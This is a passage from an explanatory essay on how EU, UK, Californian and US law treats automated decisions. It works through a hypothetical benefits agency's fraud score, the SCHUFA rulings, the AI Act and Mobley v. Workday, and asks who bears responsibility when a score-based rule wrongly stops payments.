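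Reports of the judgments differ on who won. The headline of *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) declared a victory for the "data collectors", while Pfitzer emphasised the lower burden of proof. Both have a point, because SCHUFA no longer has to explain every score on request, but people who lose a contract can get an explanation more easily. If the Dresden court finds that the applicants qualify, SCHUFA's 2023 letters were inadequate, and the company would have to explain how it rated and weighted the types of data and address obvious puzzles, such as the large differences between scores.

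Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, objects that people can now get a full explanation only after a score has harmed them. Someone who suspects an error before applying for a flat may have to lose the flat before getting that explanation. This is a serious drawback, because an explanation is most useful while the person can still correct the data.

SCHUFA's new score may make this less of a problem. It uses twelve published criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, and people can add up the points themselves. Hubrig doubts that it is as transparent as SCHUFA suggests, and *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the German consumer federation vzbv, reports complaints that the score is hard to understand.

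A new scoring rule in Germany's data protection law has also been in force since 20 November 2026. When the rule was a proposal, PayTechLaw said it was meant to give credit scores a specific legal basis under Article 22. If the rule meets EU requirements, a German credit agency could lawfully produce a score that counts as a decision. The agency would still have to provide safeguards, and the person scored could still ask how it reached the score.

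### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 that would make some automated decisions easier to justify. The changes are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The article currently allows an automated decision that is "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading, a lender can't use this exception if an employee could have made the decision instead. Under the Commission's text, the possibility of a human decision would no longer rule out the exception.

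The proposal would also turn the present right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The changes, which PPC Land calls fundamental, would affect some organisations more than others. Online lenders would gain the most, because they could automate a loan decision without showing that human review was impractical. The benefits agency would gain little, because it pays claimants under public law rather than a contract, so it would still need a law that authorised its rule at 0.80 and protected claimants.

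The proposal also would not settle when a score counts as a decision, so courts would still have to ask how strongly a client relied on it. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the amendments. In October 2026 the German Federal Court was still applying the existing article.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The new rules have applied since February 2026.

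A caseworker's involvement is probably meaningful if they read the wage records and letters before stopping a benefit payment, but probably not if they approve every stop within four seconds. Cases in between are harder to judge, and the Act sets no minimum review time or override rate. A regulator could therefore consider workload, training and how much effort it takes to disagree with the advice, but an agency can't be sure in advance that its process will pass.

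The UK restricts automated decisions less than the EU does. UK organisations can generally make significant automated decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply when a decision uses sensitive data such as health records. With these safeguards, the benefits agency could keep its automatic rule for an ordinary unemployment claim, but it might have to drop the rule for a disability claim.

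The UK test also focuses on the person who takes part in the decision, so it is less clear how it applies to a separate scorer. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling, but they don't have to follow it because it came after the UK left the EU.

### Replacing human judgement in California

California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement more precisely. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in matters such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

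A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A caseworker who looks only at the score doesn't count as involved, however much authority they have, and neither does one who studies the whole file but can't restart a payment.

An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology that people used as a key factor in their own decisions. That was close to the CJEU's "draws strongly" test, but the regulator removed it from the final version. A lender can now give a score great weight without the rules applying, provided an employee also properly reviews the other evidence.

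The benefits agency is outside these rules because they apply to businesses and don't list public benefits among the decisions they cover. They would apply to a private lender with the same arrangement if its software refused applicants automatically or its staff approved every refusal in four seconds.

The three requirements could miss some of the pressures that make people defer to the advice. For example, a lender's employee who has to spend twenty minutes writing a justification for every override still seems to satisfy the definition.

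### Can a clinician check the recommendation?

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the developer must intend clinicians to be able to examine the reasons for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The 2022 version expected software to offer a list of options rather than a single answer. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A doctor may find a single recommendation more convenient than a list, but a hospital can also turn it into a standing order more easily.

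The FDA's rules don't apply to benefit claims, but a similar test for fraud software would give a different result from the European and British tests. Suppose the developer's screen shows which wage records and addresses led to a score of 0.85, and explains how the model used them. Caseworkers could check the reasons, so the product would probably count as advice. It would still count as advice after the agency programmed its payment system to stop every claim scoring above 0.80, because the developer's product and intentions wouldn't have changed.

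A product that showed only the number would fail the test, even at an agency where caseworkers spent an hour on each file. The test therefore helps in deciding what a developer should build, but it can't show whether a particular office has stopped checking. The nurse in Nevada who refused to give fluids knew enough to question the sepsis flag, and the pressure to give them came from the hospital's protocol.

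### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act also regulates systems largely according to their intended purpose. It classifies certain uses as high-risk, including public authorities' use of AI to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce or revoke them. Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these requirements, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like this one.

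A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from that classification if it poses no significant risk of harm and does not materially influence decisions. One way to qualify is to perform only a preparatory task for a human assessment. Software that translates a claimant's letters or sorts documents into folders could qualify. Before putting the system on the market, the developer must document why it considers the system exempt.

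The fraud model's developer might argue that a score "for caseworker review" is also preparation. SCHUFA made a similar argument about its credit scores, but the CJEU rejected it because accepting it would have left people without protection. The AI Act instead bars any system on the high-risk list from using the exemption if it profiles people. A fraud probability calculated from someone's wages and address history evaluates that person's reliability or behaviour, so it is almost certainly profiling.

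The model would therefore probably be high-risk from the first day, when caseworkers still read every file. Because the classification doesn't depend on hidden changes at the agency, it gives the developer a stable answer but can't show whether advice has become an automatic decision.

### One agency under five tests

To make the results for the benefits agency easier to compare, the table ignores each law's rules on which organisations it covers. It shows three arrangements: caseworkers read each file before deciding, caseworkers spend four seconds on each stop and approve them all, or the software stops payments by itself at a score of 0.80. The FDA row assumes that the product shows understandable reasons for its score.

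| Test | Caseworkers read the file | Caseworkers approve in four seconds | Software stops the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Probably advice | Probably an automated decision | Automated decision |
| UK, meaningful involvement | Advice | Probably an automated decision | Automated decision |
| California, replacing human decisions | Advice | Automated decision | Automated decision |
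| FDA, checkable reasons | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| EU AI Act, intended purpose | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |

Article 22, the UK Act and California's rules give the same result in these examples, but they could give different results for an office where staff are careful and the model is accurate. Suppose caseworkers read 500 files scored above 0.80 and stop payment on the 496 that are fraudulent. Under the UK and California tests, these would be human decisions, since the caseworkers considered the evidence. Under Article 22, a court that looked mainly at outcomes could treat them as automated, because a high score led to a stopped payment in almost all cases, the same pattern the CJEU described at the banks. The agency would need records of what its caseworkers read, or results from seeded-error tests, to show that they had not simply followed the score.

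The German presumption could make this problem more common if courts extended it to benefits. Any claimant who lost a payment soon after the model scored the claim could point to the timing, even if a caseworker had spent an hour on the file. Evidence of careful work should be enough to rebut that argument, but an agency that had kept only the scores and the final decisions would have little such evidence, even if its caseworkers had done what the law required.

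Article 22 might also apply to different organisations in the two situations. SCHUFA collects data and calculates scores for its own business, so it has its own duties under the GDPR. The fraud model's developer might process claims only on the agency's instructions, and most of the duty to explain a stopped payment would then fall on the agency. The agency would need a contract requiring the developer to supply the reasons for each score. Without one, it could be unable to explain its decisions, which is the gap the CJEU tried to close.

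## Who is responsible for the outcome?

A court can rule that the benefits agency made an automated decision and still not settle who is responsible for it. Suppose an honest claimant with a score of 0.81 loses five weeks of income and falls behind on the rent. Several people contributed to this, and each can blame someone else. The agency's leaders let the backlog grow, a manager asked for the rule, a contractor wrote it, and the developer supplied the score. If caseworkers still press the button, one of them also pressed "stop".

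### Control, knowledge and many hands

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually set two conditions for holding someone responsible for an outcome. The person must have had enough control over what they did, and must have known, or been able to find out, what was likely to follow.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it can be hard to find anyone responsible for the result as a whole. Thompson preferred to judge each official by their own contribution and excuses. He thought it a mistake to automatically blame whoever is at the top, or to blame everyone collectively.

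In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that software makes the problem worse, because large teams assemble programs from other people's parts, companies treat bugs as inevitable and disclaim liability for what they sell, and users blame the computer.

When responsibility is this hard to trace, the wrong person often gets the blame. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although a light on their control panel had misled them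 about whether a valve was closed.

### Five candidates at the benefits agency

The agency decided that a score of 0.80 would stop a payment. It knew from the product guide that the developer expected a caseworker to read the file, and it held the records that would have shown how many stopped claims were honest. Not understanding the score doesn't excuse the agency, because someone could have read twenty of the stopped files. Blaming the software doesn't excuse it either, as the US government found when it tried to blame ChatGPT for the sorting of humanities grants.

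A more serious objection to blaming the agency is that an agency isn't a person. If it compensates the claimant but nobody inside it has to explain the rule, taxpayers pay for the mistake and the same office can repeat it.

The manager who requested the rule had more control than any other individual and knew what it would do to claimants. In the manager's defence, honest people were already waiting six weeks for a decision, and someone else had set the staffing budget. But the manager could have shortened the queue by automating payments of low-scoring claims instead, which would have put the agency's money at risk rather than the money claimants needed for rent. Senior officials share the blame if they knew how the office was coping or deliberately avoided finding out.

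Once the rule is in place, no caseworker reviews the claim before payment stops. A caseworker whose name appears at the bottom of the letter would take the blame for a decision they didn't make. Responsibility is harder to judge when a caseworker has to press a button to stop the payment. The daily target leaves several minutes for each claim, so it doesn't fully excuse a caseworker who approves every stop in four seconds. Another caseworker might read the file, see that the claimant is probably honest, and still press "stop" because continuing the payment would require a written justification that takes twenty minutes. That caseworker has done something wrong, but the manager made it harder to do the right thing.

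Staff can also report a bad rule or refuse to follow it, as the emergency nurse in Nevada did, but he needed a doctor to back him. An organisation that relies on its most junior staff to be that brave has already left them to take the blame if something goes wrong.

The developer knew better than anyone how often the score is wrong. It could probably foresee that some customers would automate refusals, since benefits agencies often have backlogs and the product returns a number that other software can read. But the developer told customers to have a caseworker review each claim, and it had no access to the system where the agency added the rule. If foreseeing a misuse were enough for blame, the makers of most useful tools would be responsible for their customers' misuse of them.

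A fairer test is how likely and harmful the misuse was, and how easily the developer could have prevented it. A warning beside the score takes little effort to add and reaches every customer. A developer that left it out deserves some blame, but in this case much less than the agency, which had already read the same warning in the guide.

The contractor is an *integrator*, someone who connects one company's product to another's systems. The contractor knew what the new line of code would do but probably had no idea how often a score of 0.80 is wrong. The job was an afternoon's work on a client's instructions, which is a weak basis for blame. Still, a careful contractor would have asked whether anyone had tested if the score was reliable enough to stop payments, as a builder would ask whether a wall is load-bearing before removing it. A company that sells the connection as a product, with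 a built-in field for the cut-off, has much more control, and its responsibility is closer to the developer's.

Blaming the manager more doesn't require blaming the developer less. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed in 1974 that holding one person responsible doesn't leave less responsibility for others. Compensation is different because the claimant lost a fixed sum and should receive it only once. Legal rules therefore have to determine who pays, even when several people are fully to blame.

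### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case on this point concerns hiring. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that from 2017 onwards he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

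Workday says employers make the decisions. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring processes," a spokesperson told HR Dive, adding that the tools look only at job qualifications. The company's lawyers also argued that American discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, not software vendors.

Those laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be such an agent if Mobley's account was true. Her reason was that Workday's customers had allegedly given it the traditional employer's task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, and it made no difference that software did this work instead of a person.

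Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that deliberately builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening before anyone could sue it for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were exempt too, Lin reasoned, nobody would be liable. This is a legal example of the problem of many hands. The employer has the control but the vendor has the knowledge, so neither is liable under a rule that requires one party to have both.

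She also set a limit. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program plays no part in choosing whom to hire.

Mobley lost several of his other arguments. Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself, and that Mobley had not shown that Workday intended to discriminate. His main remaining claim was *disparate impact*, which means that a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Lin made no finding about what Workday's software did.

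In May 2025, Judge Lin let the age claim go forward provisionally on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had objected that it doesn't recommend or screen out candidates, so nobody could belong to such a group. But one of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" to the employer. Lin wrote in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that someone rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software never rejects anyone by itself.

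She excluded applicants whom the software had screened only on criteria that the employer alone had chosen. That leaves a difficult intermediate case, in which the vendor calculates the score and the employer picks the cut-off. Suppose a tool's scores follow bell curves with the same spread for groups A and B, but group B's average is half a standard deviation lower. One employer sets its cut-off one standard deviation below group A's average, and another sets it one standard deviation above.

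| Employer's cut-off | Group A who pass | Group B who pass | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82% |
| High | 15.9% | 6.7% | 42% |

Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign of discrimination. The first employer narrowly meets this threshold and the second falls far below it, even though the vendor gave both identical scores. Workday therefore has a point when it stresses that each customer configures the tools. But the cut-offs alone could not have produced this gap if the groups' scores had not already differed.

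According to the 2025 order, Workday acknowledged that it can see which customers have switched on its AI features. It said its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data except under a court order. So it could tell where its scores were in use without routinely seeing what happened to the applicants. The fraud model's developer would be in roughly the same position if it hosted the product.

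### The case in 2026

Early in 2026, Lin held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's running list of events in the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The list also includes a 1 June ruling that Workday doesn't have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protects it. Companies may test more honestly if they know their opponents won't read the results. But the plaintiffs lose what could be the best evidence of whether Workday knew about any disparity, and the moral case against a developer depends partly on what it knew.

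On 22 June Lin refused to dismiss the claims under California's employment discrimination law, even though some of the plaintiffs live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that she also rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Under California law an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove a case against each employer first, which would be close to impossible for someone rejected by a hundred of them. Lin removed two additions to the lawsuit, a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory based on Workday's own hiring, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

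In September the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify their case against Workday as a class action. They cite a Workday witness who testified that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

*Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes two filings that Workday made in reply on 10 November. One opposes the class action, and the other asks Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those people. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed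 feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison would be strong evidence if it covered all applicants. But people joined the lawsuit because employers had turned them down, so they would report mostly rejections from both kinds of employer whether or not the software was biased. Comparing one employer's decisions before and after it switched a feature on would be far more informative.

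Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate or that the company is liable. A win for the plaintiffs wouldn't automatically help the benefits claimant, because the agency theory comes from the wording of employment statutes. The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict, for example, depends instead on what the insurer promised its members.

### The AI Act and a change of purpose

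American courts are dividing responsibility after harm occurs, whereas the EU's AI Act assigns duties beforehand, mainly to the *provider* and the deployer. The provider markets a system under its own name and is usually its developer.

Under EU law, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and tell the people affected that it is using the system. A public agency must also assess the effects on people's rights before first using the system. The EU has now postponed these duties. National Law Review reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for uses such as employment and credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public benefits are on the same list of high-risk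 uses.

These duties would cover much of what went wrong at the benefits agency. If the instructions require caseworker review, a rule that stops payments automatically breaches them. If caseworkers have no realistic chance to disagree, the agency has not given them useful authority. The Act therefore makes the organisation responsible for workload, whereas a court might otherwise have blamed the caseworker.

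The EU AI Act requires a provider to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Labelling the product "for human review" doesn't fulfil the provider's own duties. The EU has been less firm about training. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a May 2026 text that would require organisations only to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, where the original required them to ensure a sufficient level.

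A deployer can also become the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose the agency had asked a general chatbot to rate each claim from 0 to 1 instead of buying a fraud model. The chatbot's developer did not intend it for benefit decisions. By giving it that purpose, the agency would take on the provider's duties to test and document the system, and it probably couldn't meet them.

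The rule is harder to apply to the original case. The fraud model was already high-risk when caseworkers read every file, so making its advice an automatic decision didn't move it into that category. The agency would become the provider only if it had made a "substantial modification", which the Act defines to include a change to the system that alters the purpose the provider assessed it for. "For caseworker review" is arguably part of that purpose, and the agency abandoned it. But the agency did not change the model. It added one line to its own case-management software, and a court might find that the AI system itself had not changed.

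The first reading seems better, because the second would reward deployers for building their gates outside the product. If courts adopt the second, the agency will still have breached its duties as a deployer, but nobody will have to test the model for use in stopping payments.

The original purpose can also be hard to identify. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that this is particularly hard with general-purpose and agentic systems. More companies may be involved, too. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes between companies that build a base model, those that adapt it, those that integrate it into a product, and those that deploy the result. An integrator that sells the finished product under its own name would normally be its provider, however little of the technology it made.

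### Who pays when a product is defective?

The AI Act provides for fines, but it doesn't entitle an injured person to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does, and it will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Nissenbaum had recommended strict liability of this kind for important software thirty years earlier.

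A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. A court must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, including some misuse. The directive's preamble gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A clinician who stops checking sepsis alerts after a hundred false ones is in a similar position, so a developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen this. According to the preamble, a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe.

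Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product first went on sale. The new directive removes that defence for defects caused by software updates the manufacturer controls, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable for it as a manufacturer. A hospital that picks a cut-off from the range on the settings page probably hasn't modified the product, because the manufacturer planned for that choice.

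Suppose an update raises a sepsis tool's scores, the hospital's software orders fluids for a patient with failing kidneys, and the patient is injured. If the tool was defective, its manufacturer can't reduce the patient's compensation by pointing out that the hospital linked the order to the score. The manufacturer would have to pay, then try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

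The benefits claimant would get nothing under the directive, which covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. Loss of income alone doesn't qualify, nor does discrimination. A badly set threshold tends to cause harms such as a wrongly refused loan, job or welfare payment, so its victims will still depend on national law and its older rules about fault.

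### Three versions of the case

Suppose first that the developer had built the rule into its product, so that payment stops at 0.80 unless the customer changes the setting, and the agency doesn't change it. The developer would then bear much more of the responsibility. It chose the number without knowing any agency's claimants, and the history of defaults such as Rekognition's 80% gave it good reason to expect customers to keep the setting. Under the AI Act, the agency could say that it had followed the instructions, while the developer would have to show that people could properly oversee a system that stops payments on its own.

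People can reasonably disagree about how much this excuses the agency. One view is that a public body with lawyers and a data team makes a choice when it accepts a default, just as it does when it types a number. Another is that a default is a recommendation from the developer, who knows the model best, and a small agency is entitled to trust it. The second view is more convincing for technical settings, such as how often the model refreshes its data. But the agency needed no technical knowledge to see that its own duties were at stake in deciding whether to cut off someone's income before anyone had read their file. The agency and the developer would both deserve serious blame.

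In the second version, the settings page shows a warning that nobody has tested the score for stopping payments without review. The manager closes the warning and enters 0.80. The agency can no longer claim ignorance, and the manager can claim it least of all. The developer's responsibility depends partly on where it put the warning, because a sentence deep in a manual mostly protects the developer, while a message that appears as the manager sets the threshold might prevent the harm.

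People disagree about what a developer owes after it has given a good warning. The warning went to the agency, and the person who lost the rent money never saw it. Many people would still say that the developer owes nothing more, since a competent customer made an informed decision. But if the developer hosts the product and can see that forty of its fifty customers have dismissed the message, it knows the warning doesn't work, and it accepts the result by continuing to sell the setting. It could disable automatic refusal, or enforce its contract if its usage policy forbids such decisions. A developer that sees no usage data is far less responsible, which unfortunately gives developers a reason not to look at the data.

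In the third version, the agency tested 0.80 carefully under version 1 of the model, then installed version 2 without changing the cut-off. In the earlier example, this raised the number of honest people who lost their payments from 6 to 36 in every 10,000 claims. The developer knew that version 2 gave higher scores and the agency knew what happened at 0.80, but neither had both facts unless one of them asked or told the other.

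The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Here that is probably the developer, which could have added one sentence to the release notes telling all its customers that scores are higher in this version and that they should retest their cut-offs. If the developer did so and the agency ignored the warning, most of the responsibility moves to the agency. If the developer installed the update remotely without notice, nearly all of the increase is its fault. If the notes mentioned only better accuracy, the two share the blame, because an agency that uses software to stop people's income ought to check a new version before relying on it. If the agency had read twenty newly stopped files, it would have found about eight honest claimants, compared with about three before the update.

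People who agree on all this could still disagree about how much the developer should pay. Suppose version 1 would have stopped the same 6 honest claimants, so the update added 30. None of the 36 can prove which group they belong to, but each has a five-in-six chance of being among the 30. If a court could award lost payments and asked only what was more likely than not, the developer would have to compensate all 36, including the 6 whom the update didn't affect. A court could instead make the developer pay five-sixths of every claimant's loss. The developer's total payment would then match the harm the update caused, but the 30 people it hurt would each have to recover the last sixth from the agency.
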